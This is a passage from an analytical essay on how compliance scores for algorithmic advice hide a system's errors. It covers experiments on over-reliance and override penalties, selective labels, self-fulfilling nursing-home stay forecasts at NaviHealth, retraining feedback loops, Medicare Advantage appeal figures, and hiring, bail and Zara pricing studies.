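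According to the researchers' press release on ResponseSource, managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the algorithm's advice, even when doing so was the better decision and led to a better outcome. This is a flat penalty, as described above, because it applied even to people who were right. The decision-makers responded by relying too much on the algorithm.

The managers knew that overrides tended to be in their own interest, but they still blamed people for overriding recommendations, according to *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of a seminar that Kremer gave. So explaining to managers that overrides are often useful may not be enough to stop them from penalising staff.

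The size of the bonus cuts matters a great deal, since a penalty of 1 against a stake of 10 would raise the threshold for objecting only from 0.5 to 0.55. Neither the press release nor the seminar summary gives a figure. The press release also concludes that "many organisations" rely too much on AI, which a laboratory experiment cannot establish. It adds that decisions get worse when people have algorithms to advise them, whereas the seminar summary says only that organisations gain less from AI than they could. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* repeats the broader claim about organisations but describes no evidence beyond the same experiment.

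The researchers based their theory on anecdotes about managers who press staff to follow an algorithm but still blame them when the result is bad. Under such a manager, following the advice also carries some risk, but staff still have a reason to follow it if overriding it is riskier.

That can happen even if the employer never punishes anyone for an override. In a laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that people could avoid punishment more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than by delegating it to another person. Following advice isn't quite the same as delegating, but a worker may hope for a similar excuse. Suppose a worker normally loses 10 for a wrong decision, but only 5 if they were following the system. The worker will then override only when more than 67% sure that the advice is wrong, which is the same threshold as for a penalty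 of 10 for mistaken overrides in the table above. An employer who wants honest objections therefore has to look at how it treats both people who followed bad advice and those who rejected good advice.

### When the worker didn't look

A worker who follows a wrong recommendation may have suppressed an objection, or may have had none because they didn't check the recommendation. A log of accepted recommendations looks the same in both cases.

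For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier field experiment on this problem, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose candidates for a software engineering job. Each reviewed 44 applications, which Dell'Acqua built from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability. The recruiters were told to judge candidates only on that ability, so every decision had a known right answer. They had an incentive to choose the best candidates and could freely reject the AI's advice.

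Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on each application, were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically and judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the lower-quality AI. Those with the lower-quality AI put in more effort and got better at working with it over time.

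Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences. Their habit of thinking for themselves helped when the AI was poor, because they could improve on its advice, but did harm when the AI was perfect.

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a model in which checking a candidate takes effort but always reveals the right answer. The recruiter checks only if the AI leaves enough doubt to make the effort worthwhile. A better AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates and misses the AI's mistakes among the rest. The table shows the results for a recruiter who skips the check when the AI's signal makes them at least 80% sure, assuming half of all candidates are good.

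| AI's error rate by itself | Candidates the recruiter doesn't check | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no use at all) | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 3% | 94% | 1.2% |

Final errors are highest when the AI is good enough to make the recruiter careless but still wrong fairly often. Beyond that point, improving the AI reduces final errors. The zero in the first row depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that a recruiter who checks is never wrong. In practice, a recruiter with a useless AI would still make ordinary human errors. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about what people stop checking than to buy worse software, though Athey, Bryan and Gans show in theory that an organisation that needs a person's effort may choose to invest less in making its AI reliable.

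People may also check less because of how an employer describes the system. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers research that Emma Wiles of Boston University published with the Boston Consulting Group in July 2026. The research found that managers review an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker instead of software.

Inattention doesn't require a penalty, so staff might still accept bad advice after their employer abolished its compliance target. But a penalty can make inattention worse. Checking a recommendation is useful to a worker only if they might act on what they find. Suppose that one recommendation in five is wrong, a right decision is worth 10 to the worker, and checking always reveals the truth. Without a penalty, checking is worth an average of 2, because it turns a wrong decision into a right one a fifth of the time (0.2 ×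 10). A flat penalty of 6 for objecting reduces that to 0.8 (0.2 × 4), and a penalty of 10 reduces it to nothing. A worker who has learned that objecting never benefits them may therefore stop looking for reasons to object, and could then honestly say they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

By the same reasoning, giving workers a larger stake in being right should make them check more, but not necessarily override more. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with help from an algorithm. People with financial incentives relied on the algorithm more than those on fixed pay. The later version of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, reports that people with incentives also spent longer on the task. Someone who works harder may well conclude that the advice is good. However, *When Thinking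 Pays Off* (2025) found that some other pay schemes reduced over-reliance.

### When being watched makes people use AI less

Workers sometimes worry that they will look bad for agreeing with the system. In July 2025, Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorize images. The job took about half an hour and paid $10. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. An HR specialist would review the workers' anonymous profiles, and the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay.

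Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see and told the workers what that would be. For one group, the profile showed only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For others, it also showed how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to pick whoever was likely to be most accurate in another session with the same AI.

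Workers whose use of the AI was private switched to its answer in 30.5% of cases. When the specialist could see how often they switched, the figure fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also turned down more good advice and didn't become better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

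To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profiles would say that they worked hard, were skilled, or had confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, the share who chose confidence in their judgement more than doubled. They seem to have worried that accepting a lot of advice would make them look unsure of themselves.

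Workers had reason to worry that using the AI would lower their ratings. Almog rehired some of them to rate others, with pay that depended on how accurately the person they were paired with did the next job. The raters still marked people down for using the AI. On average, they penalised three extra accepted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer, so a worker who corrected one error by accepting three more recommendations would have received a slightly lower rating.

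Almog also found that telling workers the specialist knew all the candidates had strong records on the platform didn't reduce the effect. In a companion study, people used the AI less when others could see them do it, even though it made no difference to their pay.

These workers were doing a short task for an employer they had never met, with no target for following the AI and no penalty for rejecting it. Almog's result shows that people won't necessarily follow the AI more when an employer makes AI use visible without scoring compliance, but a compliance score could still have that effect.

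### Which way the pressure goes

Almog's experiment fits the earlier calculation if following the advice can also carry a penalty. Call that penalty *m*. The worker then overrides when

**q > 1/2 + (k − m)/(2b)**

so what matters is the difference between the two penalties. With b = 10, a penalty of 6 for overriding and 2 for following gives a threshold of 0.7. If the two penalties are reversed, it is 0.3, and the worker will reject some advice that they think is probably right.

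Whether observers penalize a person more for following advice or for departing from it depends partly on what they think agreement means. The managers in Kremer and colleagues' study were rewarding someone for a past decision, and may have seen departing from the advice as overstepping. The evaluators in Almog's experiment were choosing whom to hire again. Someone choosing between candidates wants to know what each would add, and may credit the AI for a recommendation the candidate accepted.

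Workers may face either judgement even when observers can see their results. The evaluators on Upwork knew how accurate each worker was, and the managers in the laboratory cut bonuses even when departing from the system's recommendation turned out well. When results take months to appear, as in child welfare, observers have less information to judge a worker by, other than whether the worker agreed with the system.

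Formal rules usually encourage workers to follow the AI, because they place burdens on workers who override it and rarely on those who agree. Pressure to disagree is more likely to come from colleagues or from a worker's fear of seeming replaceable. Almog gives the example of a radiologist who rarely departs from the AI's diagnosis and whose supervisors notice this.

The same person can be under pressure both to follow the AI and to override it. A hospital might require radiologists to explain in writing why they rejected an AI finding, while their colleagues think less of anyone who never rejects one. A radiologist could satisfy both by disagreeing on minor findings, where the explanation is short and a mistake does little harm, and going along with the AI on serious ones. Their override rate would look acceptable even though they had stopped correcting the AI's most harmful mistakes.

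## How the system's errors drop out of the records

When a worker follows bad advice to protect their score, the log entry looks the same as one for good advice. If enough workers do this, the people responsible for the system stop hearing about most of its mistakes. They may not suspect a problem, because the workers' decisions can improve slightly at the same time.

### A thousand recommendations

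Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong. Before the employer scores compliance, workers correct 48 of the errors and carry out the other 32. They also mistakenly override 46 right recommendations. The employer then introduces a compliance score, and workers start overriding only when they are almost certain the system is wrong. They now correct 10 errors and mistakenly override 2 right recommendations.

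The table also includes a more careful group of workers. Before scoring begins, they correct the same 48 errors but override only 23 right recommendations. After it begins, they behave like everyone else.

| | Unscored workers | More careful unscored workers | Scored workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 874 | 897 | 918 |
| Mistaken overrides | 46 | 23 | 2 |
| Uncorrected errors | 32 | 32 | 70 |
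| Correct overrides | 48 | 48 | 10 |
| **Compliance rate** | 90.6% | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| **Wrong decisions** | 78 | 55 | 72 |

For the ordinary workers, scoring cuts wrong decisions from 78 to 72, which an employer could fairly call an improvement. But the system itself is no better, and workers now expose 10 of its errors, down from 48. For the more careful workers, scoring hides just as many errors and also raises wrong decisions from 55 to 72.

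Once the score is in place, both groups produce the same log, with 12 overrides in 1,000 recommendations. An employer who has only that log can't tell whether the score helped. The score suppresses 38 correct overrides, so it reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if it also prevents more than 38 mistaken overrides. For that to happen, workers must have been making more than 40 mistaken overrides before the score was introduced, and an employer who didn't review overrides then won't know whether they were.

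These totals also give every mistake the same weight. The ordinary workers make 44 fewer mistaken overrides and leave 38 more errors uncorrected. If the average uncorrected error does at least 16% more damage than the average mistaken override, the employer is worse off despite the lower total.

Even if all mistakes are equally serious, the improvement may not last, because developers can fix only the faults they know about. Suppose they fix every fault that workers expose, and workers keep catching the same proportion of errors and rejecting the same proportion of good advice. In the next 1,000 recommendations, the unscored workers receive 32 wrong ones and make about 61 wrong decisions, while the scored workers receive 70 wrong ones and make about 63 wrong decisions, so the scored workers have already lost their advantage. If developers fix only half of the exposed faults, the two groups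 make about the same number of wrong decisions by the third thousand. The developers would also have to work out which overrides exposed a real fault, since only 48 of the unscored workers' 94 overrides did.

### Agreement mistaken for accuracy

The simplest way to lose sight of errors is to treat the compliance rate as the system's accuracy. In the example, the system is right 92% of the time throughout. Before scoring, a manager who made this mistake would put its accuracy at 90.6%, which is close only because the 46 good recommendations that workers rejected happened to roughly offset the 32 bad ones they accepted. After scoring, the manager would put it at 98.8%. The software would seem to make nearly 90% fewer errors than before, although nobody had changed it.

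A more careful manager might review all 12 overrides and find that 10 were correct. The manager would then know that the system made at least 10 errors, but could easily conclude that it made only 10. The other 70 errors are among the 988 recommendations that workers accepted. Someone who checked 100 of those at random would expect to find about seven errors, which is why a later section recommends random audits.

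A misleading accuracy figure can also discourage workers from objecting. Suppose a worker notices a warning sign that is 20 times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right. Since 8% of recommendations are wrong, a recommendation with this sign has a 63% chance of being wrong. A worker who believes that only 1.2% are wrong would put the chance at about 20% and follow the advice, even with no penalty for overriding it. The log would then show one more agreement, making the system look slightly more accurate.

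### Outcomes that nobody sees

Accepted advice can be hard to check because nobody knows what would have happened if the worker had acted differently. Researchers use the term *selective labels* for data that include outcomes only for the actions people took. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy gets no laboratory result to show whether the patient had cancer.

Suppose a system advises a doctor on which patients need a biopsy. What the doctor can learn depends on what each of them chose.

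| System recommends | Doctor chooses | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Whether both were right or both were wrong |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing, unless the patient later falls ill |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Which of them was right |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing, unless the patient later falls ill |

Only cases where the doctor and the system disagree can show which judgement is better, and the doctor finds out promptly only after ordering a biopsy the system advised against.

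*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies this problem with a mathematical model of a supervisor who receives a machine's recommendation for one case after another and doesn't know whether the recommendations are better than their own judgment. Because the stakes are high, the supervisor concentrates on the best choice for the case at hand. According to ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, the supervisor trusts the machine more after following a recommendation that proves correct. If they take no follow-up action, they may never find out whether the machine was right, so their trust stays the same.

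De Véricourt and Gurkan find conditions in which the supervisor keeps consulting the machine and overruling it without ever learning whether it is better, even after many cases. In other instances, the supervisor may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. The model contains no data from real clinics, so it can't show how common either problem is. But both can occur without a compliance score or a supervisor who dislikes machines. Managers who see someone regularly overrule a system may put it down to stubbornness when that person hasn't had a chance to find out how good the system is.

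A compliance score changes which errors are discovered. If doctors have to follow the system, they carry out every biopsy it recommends, and the results show which ones were unnecessary. They also stop ordering biopsies against its advice, so nobody discovers the cancers it missed until patients become ill. The developers would see plenty of false alarms and hardly any missed cancers. They might reasonably decide to make the system recommend fewer biopsies, and it would then miss more cancers.

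Following a system's recommendation can sometimes reveal more about the system than overriding it does, if the recommended action produces a result that somebody can check. Recommendations to stop doing something often don't produce one. NaviHealth's staff, for example, told Ross and Herman that they didn't always know what happened to patients after the company stopped paying for their care.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

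An insurer can also make a forecast of how long a patient will stay in a nursing home come true by ending payment on the forecast date. Suppose the software forecasts 16 days for a patient who needs 24. If the insurer stops paying on day 16 and the patient goes home, the record shows a perfect forecast. If a case manager gets the patient the other eight days, the record shows an eight-day error, so the software looks worse even though the patient got better care.

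NaviHealth's 1% target gave case managers a reason to prefer the first result. Ross and Herman also report that the company told staff to time reviews of patients' progress so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected. A forecast will tend to look accurate if staff organise their work around it, whether or not it reflects what patients need.

In 2019, NaviHealth's algorithm forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would stay in a Wisconsin nursing home for 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

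Walter remained in the nursing home by spending her life savings and enrolling in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A database that counted all the days she spent there would show that the forecast of her stay was far too short, but one that counted only the days her insurer initially paid for would make it look almost exactly right. For a patient who couldn't afford to stay, both counts would make the forecast look right.

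Evidence of a mistake may also end up in somebody else's records. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery in Connecticut, went home from a nursing home in 2022 after NaviHealth's third attempt to end payment succeeded. He had a fever when he arrived, and his family couldn't rouse him the next morning. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. Ross and Herman don't establish that a longer stay would have prevented this, but someone who saw only the length of his nursing home stay would have no reason to ask.

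### Why a harmful model can look more accurate

Many clinical models predict whether a patient will survive or develop a complication, and these predictions can be self-fulfilling too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for patients who are likely to live longer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most.

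An example with invented figures shows how this affects the model's apparent accuracy. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | Model's discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

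*Discrimination* measures how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The model's score rises here because 20 more patients with fast-growing tumours have died. The hospital has widened the gap in survival between these patients and the others, so tumour growth has become a better predictor.

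Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this isn't a rare coincidence, using a simple case with two kinds of patient and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or nobody. If the treatment helps both kinds of patient and the hospital now gives it only to those with the better forecast, discrimination never falls. The change does harm if the hospital had been treating everyone and good if it had been treating nobody. A manager who saw only the rise in discrimination couldn't tell whether patients had been harmed or helped.

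*Calibration*, another common check, would reveal the change. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, but only 20% are now alive after six months. However, a calibration failure doesn't prove harm either, because a helpful model also loses its calibration when patients do better than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it hasn't changed patients' outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions.

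Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a helpful model can seem to fail. Suppose a model warns that a patient with sepsis will soon develop dangerously low blood pressure. Staff give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall. Someone who compares the warning with the outcome will count the warning as a false alarm. If this happens often, staff may lose confidence in a model that is preventing harm.

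Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because this compliance rate can help explain why the model seems to be getting less accurate. A lot of apparent false alarms may mean that the treatment is working if staff nearly always act on the warnings, but that explanation is much less likely if they usually ignore them.

### Retraining on accepted advice

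Developers often update a model with data from its recent use. If they treat whatever workers did as the right answer, they train the model partly on its own recommendations.

Suppose the 80 errors in the thousand recommendations all come from one fault, such as software that always chooses too large a box for a soft coat. If workers were not scored, the new training data would contain 48 of these cases with the right action and 32 with the wrong one. A model that learned the most common action would correct the mistake. If workers were scored, 10 cases would have the right action and 70 the wrong one, and the same model would repeat the mistake.

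Developers could make this worse by keeping only the recommendations that workers accepted, believing those are the most reliable examples. They would discard every correction, including all 48 from the unscored workers. The remaining data would contain the model's right answers and its uncorrected errors, with nothing to tell them apart.

Retraining can also make a small bias grow. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told Ross and Herman that "the people who are the neediest are going to suffer" when an insurer relies on a forecast like NaviHealth's. The projected stay is based on an average, so patients sicker than average may lose care too early.

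Suppose a model can't tell apart three equally common kinds of patient, who need 8, 16 and 24 days of care. It forecasts the average, 16 days, for everyone. The insurer stops paying on the forecast day, nobody can afford to stay longer, and the developers retrain the model on the latest stays.

| | Forecast for everyone | Days the three kinds of patient stay | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 16 | 8, 16 and 16 | 13.3 |
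| Second version | 13.3 | 8, 13.3 and 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Third version | 11.6 | 8, 11.6 and 11.6 | 10.4 |

The forecast keeps falling towards eight days, although patients need as much care as before. It would fall more slowly if the developers mixed the new stays with old ones. It would stop falling if staff could override the forecast for everyone who needed longer, because their full stays would then go into the data.

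Balcarcel and colleagues give an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer it to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. The hospital also refuses other transplant patients, so fewer of them survive, and when developers retrain the model, it predicts a 0% chance. In the meantime, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital won't find out because it never tries it on them.

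This example is hypothetical, and none of the workplaces described so far has a documented case of retraining making a model worse. The call-centre tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied learned from chats shaped by its own suggestions, but it showed no sign of getting worse, perhaps because its training data also recorded whether each chat had solved the customer's problem.

NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it had built its database over many years from care providers' reports, and that the database includes the care of other Medicare Advantage members. Stays that the company's own forecasts cut short may therefore be in the database. NaviHealth wouldn't disclose its exact sources, so outsiders can't tell whether those stays are included or whether the company used them to update nH Predict. With six million patients in the database, a few thousand shortened stays would probably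 make little difference to the average.

Developers can try to avoid the loop by training a model to predict how likely a patient is to survive with a particular treatment and without it, rather than just how likely the patient is to survive. Balcarcel and colleagues call this *prediction under intervention*. It works best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it depends on strong assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others didn't. If a hospital has stopped giving ECMO to transplant patients altogether, a model can't learn from its recent records how well those patients would do with it.

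### What appeals reveal

When an insurer refuses to pay for care, the patient can appeal even if the staff didn't object. Someone then has to review the decision, which can reveal an error that staff let through. But most patients don't appeal, and those who do may not be typical.

The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from an allegation in the Lokken plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials. The plaintiffs cite no source for the allegation and make it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but haven't yet proved it.

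The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. That paper found that customers of plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 0.2% of denied claims for in-network care. These aren't Medicare Advantage plans, so the figure doesn't show how many patients assessed with nH Predict appealed. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported the 90% and 0.2% figures together as if both described UnitedHealthcare's patients.

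If patients appealed 200 of 100,000 denials and won 180, the 90% reversal rate would apply only to the appealed denials. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examines requests for admission to nursing homes. PALTmed (2026), a medical association for nursing-home and rehabilitation care, summarises the figures from 19 companies for June 2024.

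| | All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 (KFF) | Nursing-home admissions, June 2024 (HHS OIG) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | 18% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 95% |
| **Share of all denials that appeals reversed** | 9% | 17% |
| **Share of all denials that appeals upheld** | 2% | 1% |
| **Share of all denials that nobody appealed** | 88.5% | 82% |

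Insurers reversed about 380,000 decisions in 2024 alone, but these figures don't show how many of the remaining denials were wrong. The inspector general's report, as quoted in AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, concludes that insurers initially denied some people necessary care, and says that the overturn rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed".

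Those denials may have been more justified than the ones patients contested, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But appealing takes persistence and help. After UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's care in 2020, her daughter made about 100 phone calls, found an advice agency to take the case and lost two appeals before a judge ruled in her favour. A sicker patient without a relative to do this might have had an equally strong case and never appealed. Millam's two lost appeals also show that a denial can be wrong even when an appeal against it fails.

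A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake with the information it had. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a required document. Appeal outcomes also depend on insurers' incentives. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) reports the inspector general's suggestion that this may encourage plans to review their denials closely at the first appeal. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed, compared with 43% for large insurers on the federal marketplace, where there is no automatic outside review. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the marketplace insurers' denials were more accurate.

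Those 2025 figures can also hide important differences between insurers and between kinds of care. Insurers had to publish the share of appeals that succeeded, but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reported 0% might have rejected every appeal or received none. Insurers also didn't have to report different kinds of care separately, although KFF reports that they refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 12% for nursing homes.

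These figures mostly concern permission to start care, so none of them directly measures nH Predict's discharge dates. For decisions to end rehabilitation, Ross and Herman found that fast-track appeals across Medicare Advantage rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. Enrolment also grew during those years, and the total includes insurers that didn't use NaviHealth, so the increase doesn't show that nH Predict's forecasts got worse.

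*UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that a UnitedHealth review published in November found minor problems with how UnitedHealthcare develops its medical policies. The review didn't evaluate how staff apply those policies to patients. Staff can refuse care that a sound policy allows, so the review couldn't show how many denials were wrong.

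An appeal can correct one decision without changing what the insurer does next. A former NaviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. She said this almost always led to another denial. NaviHealth said it might deny payment again because it disagreed with the outside reviewer or because an obstacle to going home had been removed, for instance when someone installed a wheelchair ramp.

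NaviHealth also tracked how many appeals each case manager's patients made. Amber Lynch, the case manager who said she was fired partly over her length-of-stay figures, recalled her supervisor telling her, "Your appeals are high." In 2023, another supervisor showed staff that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to patients' stays within a few months. NaviHealth said it asked about appeals to understand unresolved problems and wasn't trying to interfere with patients' rights. But a case manager whose supervisor complains about appeals has a reason to talk patients out of them. If a patient goes home on the forecast date without appealing, the forecast looks correct, and the company has no record of an appeal that might have shown it was wrong.

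## When following the system gives better decisions

An employer might accept that compliance scoring hides some of a system's errors if it also prevents enough mistakes by workers. Suppose the system is right more often than the people it advises, and they can't tell when it is wrong. Most of their overrides will then replace good advice with something worse. A score that discourages every override will block some real corrections but prevent more mistakes than it causes. Workers may doubt this because they will remember the errors they had to let through and may never learn of the good advice they would have rejected.

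There is good evidence for this argument. Studies of hiring, bail hearings and shop pricing have all linked overrides with worse results on average.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms hiring for the same kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay longer. They adopted an online test of computer skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work, which rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whoever they preferred.

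Different locations adopted the test at different times, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then counted how often each manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. To get an exception rate, they divided this count by the largest number of such exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test mainly because they learned something useful in interviews, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

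Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired in a later month, so the researchers could compare how long they stayed with how long the people chosen ahead of them did. Green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, which could be chance. Managers also don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, because in the firms that recorded output per hour, those who made more exceptions didn't hire faster workers.

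The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. It may not hold for other kinds of work. These employees worked alone on one task, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. An interviewer's impression may be more useful when the job involves teamwork or complex decisions. The study also compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it can't show that making none is best.

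### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 decisions about pretrial release, made by 62 bail judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

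This is a selective labels problem, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date. The researchers worked around it in three steps.

1. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants.
2. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if a judge released everyone in that group.
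3. They compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants, starting with those it considered safest. A judge therefore didn't look worse just for being lenient.

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though the second figure is less certain. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

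The other 10% of judges, or about six people, did better than the algorithm. A compliance rate wouldn't have identified them, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

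On these figures, requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would have reduced misconduct, although it would also have overruled the few judges who could improve on it. Exempting those few would be better still, but the court would have trouble identifying them. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, but the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to rely on.

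Pressuring judges to follow an algorithm may not have the same effect as replacing them with it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. An election isn't a compliance target, and voters may have made judges more cautious about releasing anyone. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers could observe outside pressure raising compliance, and decisions didn't clearly improve.

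### Zara's discounts

The fashion retailer Zara got managers to follow good advice more often without scoring them on it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes software that recommended price cuts during Zara's end-of-season sales. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the software raised revenue from those sales by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it more widely and let managers override it. Zara expected them to follow it voluntarily because their pay rose with the revenue they brought in.

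Many managers didn't follow the software's price recommendations. During the winter 2010 sales, they accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them. Often, the software recommended keeping a price for another week and the manager cut it anyway.

Managers were used to cutting prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sales, and they kept judging prices this way. The software was trying to earn as much as possible overall, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. The longer the remaining stock would take to sell, the more likely managers were to reject the recommended price. They did so out of habit rather than because they had information the software lacked. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more often earned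 less revenue. Slow-selling stock may explain some of that difference, since it would both reduce revenue and tempt managers to cut prices.

Zara changed managers' screens to show the revenue figure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether the figure was good. After both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers accepted was 9.5 percentage points higher. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca advise companies in Zara's position to help managers understand the software rather than impose or monitor adherence.

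### Hotline staff who resisted wrong scores

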